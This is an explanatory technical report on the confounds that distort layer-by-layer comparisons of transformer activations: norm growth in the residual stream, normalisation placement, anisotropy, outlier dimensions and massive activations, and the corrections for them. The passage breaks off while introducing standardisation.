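# Activation size and other confounds in comparing the layers of a transformer

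## What changes between layers besides the information they carry

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3. After the last layer, the model converts each vector into a prediction of the next token. The vectors inside the stack are the model's activations. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, spend much of their time measuring these activations.

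Researchers often compare layers by plotting one number per layer against layer number. The number might measure how similar two occurrences of a word are, how many dimensions the vectors fill, or how well a simple classifier can recover some fact from them. The shape of the curve may reflect different kinds of processing in early and later layers, but it can also reflect changes in the vectors that may have little to do with what they encode. From layer to layer, the vectors get longer and lean towards a common direction, and a few coordinates and a few tokens take on disproportionately large values.

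### The residual stream

This report concerns mainly decoder-only transformers, the GPT-style design in which a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it.

 Each layer of such a model has two sublayers. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that over one layer:

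hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + (attention output of layer l) + (MLP output of layer l)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running vector h the residual stream. At any depth, it is the token's original embedding plus the sum of every sublayer output so far. They say that a sublayer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, and whatever one sublayer writes stays there unless a later one writes its negative. The length of the sum depends on how long the individual outputs are and how closely their directions align.

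### Normalisation and where it sits

Most sublayers do not work on the raw stream. A normalisation step first brings the vector to a standard size. The older version, LayerNorm, does this to a vector with d coordinates:

LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · (hᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of that one vector, while the gain g and the bias b are parameters that the model learns. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that the subtraction of the mean was dispensable, and proposed a simpler operation:

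RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √(Σ hᵢ² / d)

The root mean square (RMS) of a vector is its length divided by √d. The Llama models and many later open models use RMSNorm.

Designers have put the normalisation in different places, and the choice decides whether anything holds the stream itself to a fixed size. With F for a sublayer, the three main arrangements are:

| Placement | Update | What happens to the stream |
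|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | h ← Norm(h + F(h)) | Every sublayer's update ends by rescaling it |
| Pre-LN | h ← h + F(Norm(h)) | Nothing rescales it until the end of the stack |
| Peri-LN | h ← h + Norm(F(Norm(h))) | Nothing rescales it, but each addition has a controlled size |

The original 2017 transformer and BERT, an influential text encoder, used Post-LN. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes Pre-LN as the modern standard in language models, though it argues for a return to Post-LN. The name Peri-LN comes from *Peri-LN* (2025) by Kim, Lee and colleagues, who noticed that several open models, including Gemma 2, had begun to normalise sublayer outputs without much explanation.

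### The same input from h and from 10h

Take a Pre-LN sublayer and multiply the stream by ten before it reads:

RMS(10h) = 10 · RMS(h)

RMSNorm(10h) = g · 10h / (10 · RMS(h)) = RMSNorm(h)

The factor cancels, apart from a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. With h = (3, 4) and gains of 1, the sublayer receives roughly (0.85, 1.13), and with (30, 40) it receives the same. LayerNorm also cancels the factor, since μ and σ both grow tenfold. An analyst who works on the raw stream will measure distances between tokens that are ten times larger and variances that are a hundred times larger, even though the next sublayer's input is effectively unchanged.

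Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes normalising the inputs and outputs of every sublayer and dividing the accumulated sum of n sublayer outputs by √n. The division is safe because RMSNorm ignores scale, so the sublayers receive the same inputs with or without it. If the outputs are equally large and at right angles to one another, the plain sum grows about tenfold in length over Beam's 104 sublayers, while the rescaled sum stays the same length. A plot of raw length against depth would therefore look completely different for the two versions.

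The length of the residual vector h still affects how much a sublayer's output can change its direction. Normalization removes that length from the sublayer's input, but the sublayer adds its output u to the raw stream. Suppose u has length 1 and is perpendicular to h. Adding u turns the vector by 5.7 degrees if h has length 10, but by only 0.6 degrees if h has length 100. So h + u and 10h + u point in different directions, and the next sublayer receives different inputs from them. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, add that a Pre-LN sublayer has no access to the length of the particular vector it is about to change, so it can match the size of its output to the stream only on average across tokens.

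### Four properties that vary with depth

The norm of an activation is its Euclidean length, √(Σ hᵢ²), and a layer's typical norm is the mean or median over many tokens. In Pre-LN models, the typical norm usually rises with depth, often steeply, which makes distances, variances and dot products larger too.

Activations within a layer also tend to point in similar directions instead of spreading evenly around the origin, a property called anisotropy. The usual measure is the average cosine similarity of random pairs, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. If directions were uniform, the average would be close to zero. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) used this average as a baseline for each layer. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann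 and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports averages of 0.86 for BLOOM-560M and 0.99 for Qwen3-8B, using 5,000 random pairs. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), the average was high at every layer, with a minimum of 0.74 for CodeLlama and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder.

Such numbers mostly reflect a shared mean. Over independent pairs, the average cosine equals the squared length of the average unit vector, so a value of 0.99 means that the average unit vector has length 0.995 and the vectors hardly cancel. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that once the mean is subtracted from a cloud of points, the average cosine indicates near-perfect evenness whatever the shape of the cloud. High anisotropy in this sense is therefore compatible with very different geometries. Holmström and colleagues report 0.99 for both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but at the layer they examined in each model,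 they needed 3,477 principal components (the directions along which data vary most) to capture 98% of the variance in OPT and only 2 in Qwen3.

Layers also differ in their outlier dimensions, which are coordinates whose values are extreme for most inputs. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ranked the absolute values of all activations in a layer over 50,000 text fragments and picked the coordinates whose median value fell in the top 1%. In the last layers of eight models, they found between 4 and 38 such coordinates out of several thousand. Most of these were not outliers in earlier layers. A cosine or a distance can therefore depend heavily on a few coordinates in the middle of a model and on a different few at the end.

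Finally, a few tokens have far larger activations than the rest, especially the first token of the input (position 0). Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, traced this to single enormous values. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest magnitude was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A vector whose 4,096 coordinates all had that median magnitude would have a length of about 13, so the largest value alone makes its token's vector about 200 times longer.

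These values say almost nothing about the text.

 

Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entries in its residual stream, to their averages over 100 sequences, and perplexity on WikiText (a measure of prediction error) stayed at 5.47. When they set the same activations to zero, perplexity went to infinity. The model depends on these activations, but they act as constants, with nearly the same values whatever the input.

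### Massive activations and outlier features

Massive activations and outlier features are easy to confuse because both involve abnormally large values in a few coordinates. Sun and colleagues distinguish a massive activation, which is a single scalar at one coordinate of one token, from an outlier feature, which consists of one coordinate's values across all tokens, with large values at many of them. The term "outlier feature" comes from earlier work on compressing models and is closely related to "outlier dimension".

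They also checked whether outlier features occur in the same coordinates as massive activations. Following the earlier definition, they counted a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeded 6.0 at more than 25% of layers and 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. This gave 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None were in the coordinates that held massive activations, which were 1415 and 2533 in the smaller model and 2100 and 4743 in the larger. A remedy for one problem may therefore not fix the other. For example, dropping position 0 leaves every outlier feature in the data. Two models from one family are limited evidence for a general rule, however.

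Dropping position 0 may not remove all the massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2, they occur only on the starting token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also occur on the first full stop or line break, and in Mistral-7B, they also occur on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

The extreme values appear and disappear unusually abruptly over depth. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, tracks them sublayer by sublayer in Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 sublayers adds the extreme values, and the 62nd cancels them by adding their negatives. In Qwen3 8B, the 14th of 72 adds them, and the 70th and 72nd cancel them. An average over tokens that includes position 0 can therefore jump early, stay level through the middle layers and drop near the end. Measures such as entropy are sensitive to this pattern.

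### Confounds, and what it means for a curve to survive

A confound is a variable that changes along with the one under study and also affects the measurement, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of interest. In a layer-wise curve, the variable under study is depth. Typical norm, shared mean direction, outlier dimensions and extreme tokens all change with depth, and each can affect a measurement by itself. For example, if a model's activations at layer 20 were exactly ten times those at layer 5, their variance would be much higher, and someone might conclude that layer 20 represents finer distinctions between tokens. Dividing each vector by its own norm would remove the difference.

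The reference direction used to measure activations can also introduce a confound. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) measures activations at every layer relative to the same direction, the output direction of the token that the model finally predicts. If the direction were instead based on the token each layer would predict, a change between layers could come from the activations or from the reference direction, with no way to tell which.

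An analyst can test whether a suspected confound produces a curve by removing the confound, recomputing the measurement and comparing the two plots. The curve survives if its shape, peak location and ordering of layers stay the same. Partial survival is fairly common. If a hump remains but its peak moves from layer 12 to layer 20, the model may well have a middle phase of some kind, but the evidence no longer supports a claim about layer 12.

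A curve that flattens after a correction is harder to interpret than one that keeps its shape, because the correction can remove signal along with the confound. When Macocco and colleagues set the 36 outlier dimensions in the last layer of Pythia-12B to zero, the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 43.0% to 34.3%, whereas removing 36 random dimensions barely changed it. The growth in norm may also be useful to the model. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the learned RMSNorm gains of 16 language models follow a shared path over the layers, and proposes that growth and gains together encode depth. If so, dividing out the norm discards something the model uses, and a flattened curve could mean either that the original pattern was an artefact or that the correction removed too much.

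## How activation norms grow with depth

In GPT-2 XL, a Pre-LN model with 48 layers, the vector of a typical token gets about 4.5% longer with every layer. To measure this, two interpretability researchers in 2023 had GPT-4 write dozens of short texts that could have come from GPT-2's training data and added a few of their own. They ran the texts through the model and recorded the norm at every layer and every token position except position 0. On a logarithmic scale, the norms form a nearly straight line from layer 5 to layer 41, so growth over that range is exponential. Over those 36 steps, the norm grows by a factor of 1.045³⁶ ≈ 4.9. If nothing else about the vectors changed, their variance would be about 24 times larger at layer 41 than at layer 5.

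The researchers left out position 0 because it always holds the same end-of-text marker and its norm follows a different curve, rising sharply in the first layers, staying high, and shrinking after about layer 35. Padding tokens behave similarly. The researchers attributed this to these positions having no earlier text to attend to, which makes their vectors the same in every input. Training can therefore produce weights that add a large vector in the early layers and cancel it later.

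The norms in Meta's OPT models also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers, while those in GPT-2 small and its compressed version, DistilGPT-2, grew faster than exponentially. The curves for GPT-Neo and Pythia, two model families from the research group EleutherAI, varied more, and in some of these models the norm fell in the late layers. This surprised the researchers, who had expected norms only to rise.

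### How one write changes the norm

Whether the stream gets longer depends on the length of what a sublayer adds and on its direction. For a stream h and a write u at an angle θ to it:

‖h + u‖² = ‖h‖² + 2‖h‖‖u‖ cos θ + ‖u‖²

With r = ‖u‖ / ‖h‖ for the relative length of the write, the norm grows by this factor:

‖h + u‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + 2r cos θ + r²)

If the write is orthogonal to the stream, cos θ is 0 and the factor is √(1 + r²). If the write is parallel to the stream, the factor is 1 + r. A write that is 5% as long as the stream lengthens it by 5% when parallel, but by only about 0.1% when orthogonal. To get the 4.5% growth of GPT-2 XL, a layer could add a parallel vector 4.5% as long as the stream or an orthogonal one 30% as long. A write that points against the stream shortens it.

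Now let the stream start with length 1 and let every layer add an orthogonal vector of length 1. Each write adds 1 to the squared norm, so after n layers:

‖hₙ‖ = √(1 + n)

Figliolia and Millidge use this case as their reference for how depth alone increases the stream's norm. After 48 layers the norm is 7, and the last layer increased it by only about 1%. If the writes were all parallel, the norm would be 1 + n, or 49 after 48 layers. In both cases the percentage growth per layer falls with depth, and the curve flattens on a logarithmic plot, because a write of fixed length is a shrinking fraction of the stream.

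Exponential growth requires the writes to lengthen at the same rate as the stream. If every write has the same length r relative to the stream and the same angle to it, then every layer multiplies the norm by the same factor g, and ‖hₙ‖ = gⁿ‖h₀‖. For orthogonal writes, g = √(1 + r²). The straight line in GPT-2 XL therefore suggests that late layers add much longer vectors than early ones. The 2023 measurements show directly that MLP outputs lengthen at about the same rate as the stream, and that attention outputs do too until around layer 30.

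The stream's growth also depends on the angle between the stream and the outputs added to it. The two researchers calculated that the stream would grow much less than they observed if the measured outputs were uncorrelated with it, so the outputs in GPT-2 XL tend to point partly along the stream.

### Why later layers write longer vectors

The lengthening of the outputs is puzzling, since LayerNorm removes the length of the stream from every sublayer's input. The researchers considered two explanations.

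Later layers may have larger weights, so that they turn an input of the same size into a longer output. Alternatively, some property of the stream might pass through LayerNorm and affect the length of the output, perhaps the number of features in a vector. Suppose that a neuron outputs 1 for any clearly positive input and 0 otherwise. One vector drives a single neuron with a strength of 200, and another vector of the same length drives two neurons with a strength of 100 each. The outputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the vector with two features produces an output 41% longer, even though LayerNorm would scale both inputs equally.

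To test the role of the attention weights, the researchers measured the matrices that determine what each of GPT-2 XL's 25 attention heads per layer adds to the stream for a given input. The Frobenius norm of these matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) grew with depth at roughly the same exponential rate as the attention outputs. To test the MLP weights, the researchers fed normalised random vectors to the MLP in every layer. Since these inputs contain no information about depth, any growth in the outputs has to come from the weights. The outputs grew exponentially, and between layers 30 and 43 they grew at the same rate as the real MLP outputs.

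Both tests support the explanation that the weights get larger, but they leave much unexplained. Random inputs produced attention outputs about five times longer than the real ones. They also produced MLP outputs that were much too long, and activated about four times as many neurons as real activations did, so random vectors are a poor substitute for the sublayers' normal inputs. The norms of the MLP weight matrices also grew much more slowly than 4.5% per layer. The share of active neurons did rise exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, and it rose for random inputs too. The growth therefore seems to come from the MLP weights as a whole rather than from the size of any one matrix.

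The 2023 analysis merged each LayerNorm's gains into the weights that follow it, so growth that it attributed to weights could have come partly from the gains. *LayerRoPE*, a later paper, examines the gains separately. In LLaMA-2 7B, the gains before the MLPs increase almost steadily with depth. Larger gains give the MLP a larger input, which would usually lengthen its output. This fits the larger-weights explanation, but the evidence comes from a different model and does not show how much of GPT-2 XL's growth comes from its gains.

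The researchers suggested that training favours growth because in a Pre-LN model it is easier to overwrite information than to erase it. To erase a vector v from the stream, a sublayer has to add −v at exactly the right length, but normalisation has removed the length from its input. Suppose v has length 10 in a stream of norm 100. A sublayer whose weights suit a norm of 80 receives an input in which v makes up a tenth of the stream, so it subtracts a vector of length 8 and leaves a fifth of v behind. Adding new information that is slightly larger than the old doesn't require this precision, and the old information then makes up a smaller share of the stream.

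This guess is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and it has to account for the models whose norms fall. For those models, they proposed that training can sometimes produce weights that predict the norm well enough to cancel part of the stream. Weight decay also complicates the guess because it penalises large weights during training, which should discourage exponentially larger weights. But many training set-ups exempt the normalisation gains, so norms could grow through the gains without incurring the penalty.

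### The dilution of early writes

As the stream's norm grows, the early layers' writes become a smaller part of it. Suppose the first MLP adds a vector of length 5 to a stream of norm 100, or 5% of the stream's length. If the norm then grows by 5% per layer for thirty layers, it reaches 100 × 1.05³⁰ ≈ 432. The early write keeps its original length, but it is now only about 1.2% as long as the stream. Normalisation rescales the whole vector, so the write shrinks by the same proportion in the input to layer 30.

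A late layer that writes a vector of length 5 into a stream of norm 432 changes the stream by only 1.2%. To change it by the same proportion as the first MLP did, the layer would need to write a vector of length 21.6.

A follow-up experiment on GPT-2 XL tested how much later layers depend on early writes. It restricted every sublayer to reading the outputs of the last k layers and measured the model's prediction loss as k varied. With very small k, the loss was close to 9, against 3.14 for the intact model. The loss fell most steeply as k increased from 10 to 25 and then levelled off, as one would expect if old writes gradually lose importance. GPT-2 small showed no comparable pattern.

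The levelling off is weaker evidence than it looks. With k at 25, the restriction does not affect the first 25 layers, because they have at most 25 layers before them. A large k therefore leaves much of the computation in a 48-layer model unchanged, so the loss would recover even if early writes stayed important. Relative length is also an imperfect measure of influence, because later weights may be especially sensitive to the direction of a short early write, or a middle layer may copy that write into the stream again at a larger size.

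### Growth in other model families

More recent measurements confirm that norms usually rise with depth, but at very different rates. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured the norm of the residual stream at five layers of three models while the models solved arithmetic problems, using the final token of each prompt. The table compares their results with those for GPT-2 XL and includes the average growth per layer, calculated from the total growth.

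| Model | Layers compared | Total growth | Average per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 to 41 of 48 | 4.9 times | 4.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | 4 to 24 of 28 | 3.1 times | 5.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4 to 28 of 32 | 3.7 times | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 to 28 of 32 | 8.8 times | 9.5% |

The absolute norms differ even more. At each of the five layers, the residual stream vectors in GPT-J and Pythia were between 4.8 and 20.1 times longer than in Llama, although all three models have vectors of 4,096 coordinates. Raw distances are therefore no more comparable between models than between layers. Kumar and colleagues used only one prompt format and one token position, so averages over ordinary text could differ. They also did not measure the last few layers, where measurements in 2023 had found that the norm declined in some of the EleutherAI models.

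*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports a growth factor of 4.3 for GPT-2 small and 4.4 for Qwen3-8B over the layers it analyses, but only 1.5 for Gemma-2-2B. Gemma 2's Peri-LN design is a likely reason for the slower growth, though the models differ in many other ways.

An average growth rate per layer can also hide large differences between layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) found that in Pythia-410m the first and last layers change the norm a lot and the middle layers change it little. For 99.6% of tokens, though, each middle layer turned the stream by a similar amount, which the paper idealises as 0.45 radians, or about 26 degrees. If the writes were orthogonal to the stream, turns of that size would lengthen it by 11% per layer, or about tenfold over 22 middle layers. For the norm to stay level, each write has to point slightly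 backwards, at about 103 degrees to the stream. This suggests that Pythia-410m continually cancels part of what is already in its stream, much as the 2023 researchers had supposed for models whose norms fall.

Most of the remaining 0.4% of tokens that Liu and colleagues checked were the first tokens of documents, whose vectors hardly change direction in the middle layers. Very long vectors would produce this pattern, since a layer's update of ordinary size barely turns them. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) found in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* that position 0 is still exceptional in newer models. Its norm spikes to 310 times the usual size at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and to 11 times at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B.

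The two papers measured different relationships between the writes of different layers, which helps explain why their findings seem to disagree. Liu and colleagues measured the angle between two writes to the same token and found only weak correlations between neighbouring writes in Pythia. Gahtan and colleagues found correlated writes across 16 models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same inputs and ignores any rotation between the sets. Layers that write in orthogonal directions can still have a high CKA, so a high CKA between writes does not by itself imply that they add up to a longer stream.

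### Normalising the outputs

Pre-LN does not limit the norm of what each sublayer adds to the residual stream, whereas Peri-LN normalises each sublayer's output before adding it. Kim and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with each design and tracked the variance of their activations across depth and during training.

Before training, the variance in their Pre-LN models rose roughly linearly with depth. This is the square-root growth in norm that equal orthogonal writes would produce, and layers with random weights do write in nearly unrelated directions. The pattern did not last. By the time a model with 1.5 billion parameters had trained on 6.3 billion tokens, its variance grew exponentially with depth. In Post-LN models, the variance stayed about constant throughout. In Peri-LN models, it increased moderately, and Kim and colleagues give a simple reason. If every normalised write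 has a variance of about β₀ and is uncorrelated with the stream, then

Var(hₗ₊₁) ≈ Var(hₗ) + β₀

which adds up to linear growth in variance. The match is only approximate because the output normalisation has gains of its own, and these drift with depth during training.

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, proved limits on this growth. For a Peri-LN model with D layers, they showed that the average absolute value of a coordinate at the end of the stack is at most

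(starting size) + 2D(γ + β)

where γ and β are the largest gain and the largest bias in any output normalisation. Each of the 2D sublayers can add only a limited amount, so the average size grows at most linearly with depth and the variance at most quadratically. This is the worst case, in which all writes are parallel. The linear variance that Kim and colleagues describe is what the same limits on length give when the writes are uncorrelated with the stream, so the two results are consistent.

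For Pre-LN, Kan and colleagues found no such limit. Without weight decay, the training objective permits solutions with arbitrarily large activations. For training with weight decay, they derived an upper limit proportional to (1 + C)ᴰ, where C depends on the strength of the decay. This limit is exponential, but activations can grow more slowly, as they did when Kan and colleagues trained their own version of GPT-2 XL with well-chosen weight decay.

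Multiplying every sublayer output by 0.1 before adding it to the residual stream made the activations grow much more slowly with depth. In the Pre-LN version of GPT-2 XL, the validation loss was 2.88 with or without this change. Two models of the same size that predict text equally well can therefore have norms that grow at quite different rates, so a difference in norm growth is poor evidence for a difference in what the models have learned.

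### The curse of depth and LayerNorm scaling

Some researchers think norm growth is a cause of wasted layers. In the extreme case, a deep layer adds so little relative to the size of the residual stream that it passes its input on almost unchanged. Sun and colleagues named this problem in their 2025 paper, *The Curse of Depth*, and linked it to growing variance in Pre-LN models.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) restate Sun and colleagues' central theorem in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*. The theorem assumes that activations and weights are independent Gaussian variables with a mean of zero, and that the variance of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. Then the derivative of the last layer's output with respect to the first layer's input stays below a fixed bound, however many layers the model has. Sun and colleagues concluded that very deep layers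 must approach the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

Trained models may not meet these assumptions. In GPT-2 XL, the layers' outputs correlate with the residual stream, and in Pythia-410m, the norm barely grows in the middle layers. Muhtar and colleagues themselves describe the usual growth in Pre-LN models as slower than exponential. The theorem is best read as explaining how exponential growth could make deep layers ineffective. It doesn't establish how far this happens in any particular model.

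Their experiments also show that growth depends on more than the placement of normalisation. Activation variance was lower in models with stronger weight decay or longer training texts. Two common design features also lowered it, grouped-query attention (several attention heads share some of their weights) and mixture-of-experts layers (each token goes through only a few of many MLPs). Two Pre-LN models of equal depth can therefore have different norm curves because of choices unrelated to interpretability.

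Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm scaling as a remedy. It multiplies the normalised input of every sublayer in layer l by 1/√l, so layer 16 receives an input a quarter as large as layer 1. Smaller inputs should lead to smaller sublayer outputs and slower growth in activation norms, which is meant to make deep layers more useful.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, did not find that benefit. They trained SmolLM-style models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters with and without LayerNorm scaling. At both sizes, the models with scaling had a lower depth score, an estimate of how far along the stack the influential computation takes place. These models also reached their final predictions in earlier layers, which suggests that they used their late layers less. One possible reason is that the method shortens the late writes along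 with the stream, so the ratio between them need not improve.

This result concerns depth use in one family of models, and LayerNorm scaling may still help in other respects. *LayerRoPE* reports that a 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 50.9% on seven benchmarks with LayerNorm scaling and 48.0% with plain Pre-LN. At 554 million parameters, however, plain Pre-LN did slightly better, and in a series of narrow, very deep models, the results with LayerNorm scaling got worse beyond 96 layers.

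### Separating length from direction

Figliolia and Millidge go further and remove the norm from the residual stream. Their norm-agnostic residual network stores each token's direction as a fixed-length vector and its norm as a separate number. Every layer works only on the direction, so a write has the same effect on the direction whether the accumulated norm is 10 or 1,000.

Their first attempt was simply to multiply each write by the current norm. This makes writes proportional to the stream, and training became unstable for the reason that the arithmetic above would suggest. Early in training, sublayer outputs point largely along their inputs, so each layer multiplied the norm by a factor above 1 and the factors compounded exponentially. The final design therefore removes the parallel part of each output and keeps only the orthogonal part, at a controlled length. The norm then grows at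 each layer by

√(1 + α²m²)

where α is a learned number for the layer and m, between 0 and 1, depends on the token. Figliolia and Millidge start α at 1/√l for layer l. With m at 1, the factors multiply to √(1 + n) after n layers, the same square-root growth as for equal orthogonal writes.

In a comparison of models with 18 to 40 layers and about the same number of parameters, the norm-agnostic version had a lower training loss than the ordinary one at every depth, and the advantage was largest in the deepest models. At 18 layers, the norm in the norm-agnostic model was about 120 times smaller than in the ordinary one. The total angle through which a token's vector turned rose almost in proportion to the number of layers in the norm-agnostic models, but more slowly in the ordinary ones. This fits the idea that later layers' writes have less effect when the residual stream vector is long.

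*LayerRoPE* reports gains from the opposite change. Its method replaces each layer's separate gains with one shared set, adjusted for depth, at both the input and the output of every sublayer. Training then led to smaller inputs and longer writes, and at 1.3 billion parameters the variance of the stream was 4 to 100 times larger than in the model without the method. The modified model still reached a lower loss than Pre-LN, Peri-LN and LayerNorm scaling. Both methods therefore improve on Pre-LN, even though one produces a much shorter stream and the other a much longer one, so a large norm is unlikely to be harmful in itself. Both also control how strongly each layer's write affects the stream.

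## What each normalisation removes and what it leaves

Because activation norms usually grow with depth, most comparisons between layers need some correction for scale. Dividing all of a layer's activations by one number removes only their overall size. Whitening, the most drastic of the common corrections, also removes every difference in variance between directions.

### One scale per layer or one per token

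The mildest correction divides every activation in a layer by the same number. A natural choice is the root mean square of the norms over the layer's n tokens, with hₜ for the activation of token t:

h′ₜ = hₜ / s, where s = √(Σ ‖hₜ‖² / n)

Per-token normalisation uses a different divisor for each token:

h′ₜ = hₜ / ‖hₜ‖

Suppose two tokens have norms of 10 and 30 at layer 5, and 100 and 300 at layer 20. Dividing each layer's activations by that layer's root-mean-square norm changes the norms to 0.45 and 1.34 at both layers. This removes the growth with depth, but one token's norm is still three times the other's. Per-token normalisation makes all four norms 1, which removes the difference between tokens as well.

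Dividing out a single scale per layer can make a large difference. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starting points. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. They found the right layer 22.2% of the time with linear HSIC, an index that grows with the size of the activations, and 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, which is the same index with each layer's scale divided out.

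Per-token normalisation does more than multiply a whole layer by one number. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) plots LayerNorm's outputs, before the learned gains, against its inputs. Each token's values lie on a straight line, which is steeper for tokens with smaller variance. In deeper layers, the lines of many tokens together form an S-shape, and extreme values end up much closer to the rest. A single scale per layer would give every token's line the same slope and leave extreme values just as large relative to the others.

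*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gradually replaces h / RMS(h) with c · h during training, where c is a fixed number for each layer. The gains continue to adapt during this change, but they do not adapt when an analyst makes the same replacement in a finished model.

### The model's own normalisation

An analyst can also measure the normalised vector that the next sublayer reads. With RMSNorm, this means normalising each token's vector and then multiplying each coordinate by a fixed gain. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, trained structural probes, which are linear maps trained so that distances between words approximately match distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. Such a probe can absorb three of LayerNorm's four operations. The bias cancels when the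 probe subtracts one word's vector from another's, and the gains and the mean subtraction are fixed linear maps that can be included in the probe's matrix. The probe can't absorb the division by the standard deviation, because the standard deviation differs from token to token.

Cosine similarity has no weight matrix into which the gains can be folded. According to *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), the normalising step itself has little effect on how similar tokens are to one another, but the gains can change that similarity. For example, a gain of 0.1 on an outlier dimension removes most of that dimension's influence.

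The model's own normalisation is the right choice for studying what the next sublayer receives. It is less suitable for studying how the stream changes across layers, because each layer has different gains and the curve mixes changes in the activations with changes in the gains. Most models also normalise twice per layer, before attention and before the MLP, so the same stream can produce two curves.

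### Centring, with four vectors

Centring subtracts the layer's mean activation μ from every token:

h′ₜ = hₜ − μ

LayerNorm's mean subtraction is a different operation, since it averages the coordinates of one token, while centring averages each coordinate over many tokens.

Take four tokens with the activations (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1). They share a large first coordinate and differ only in the small ones. Their cosine similarities depend on the correction:

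| Correction | (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) | (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| One scale per layer | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Per-token normalisation | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| RMSNorm with gains (0.1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Centring | −1 | 0 |

The token vectors (10, 1, 0), (10, −1, 0), (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) have mean (10, 0, 0), so centring leaves (0, 1, 0), (0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). The first two pointed in almost the same direction before centring and now point in opposite directions. Per-token normalisation changes none of the raw cosines, because a cosine already divides by both lengths. A paper that normalises each token to unit length and then reports cosines therefore hasn't corrected for anisotropy.

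Centring leaves the Euclidean distances unchanged, at 2 for the first pair and 1.41 for the second. It raises the singular-value entropy, which measures how evenly the activations spread over directions, from 0.06 to 0.69. This entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where the shares pᵢ are the squared singular values of the matrix whose rows are the activations, divided by their total. The squared singular values are 400, 2 and 2 before centring, and only the two 2s remain afterwards.

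In real models, centring can uncover a pattern that the shared mean hides. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between patches of an image at each layer of three image models. The raw values were high at most layers. Subtracting the mean made it clearer that the similarity fell sharply, levelled off and rose again with depth. The paper used a separate mean for each image, so it also removed whatever all patches of that image had in common. Similarly, in a language model, subtracting a separate mean for each text would remove part of what the text is about, while subtracting a mean over many texts would keep it.

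### Leaving out position 0

A mean is only useful if it describes typical tokens, and one very long vector can pull it away from them. Doubling the third vector to (20, 0, 2) moves the mean to (12.5, 0, 0.25) and changes the centred cosine between (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) from −1 to 0.73, although neither of those tokens has changed. Normalising each token before centring returns the cosine to −1, so the order of the two operations matters.

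Position 0 can be far more extreme than this. In Llama-3.1-8B, its norm reaches 310 times that of other tokens. In a text of 310 tokens whose other norms were all equal, it would then account for 99.7% of the summed squared length. Such positions also distort norm statistics. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that norms varied widely among prompt tokens when it pooled early attention sinks (positions that draw a large share of the attention) with later text.

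The simplest remedy is to leave position 0 out of both the measurement and any mean or variance fitted to the layer. This doesn't alter the other activations, so every other confound remains. Per-token normalisation gives position 0 the same weight as any other token, which is often enough for an average over a long text.

### Standardisation, principal components and whitening

Standardisation centres each coordinate and divides it by its standard deviation over the layer's tokens:

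h′ₜᵢ = (hₜᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

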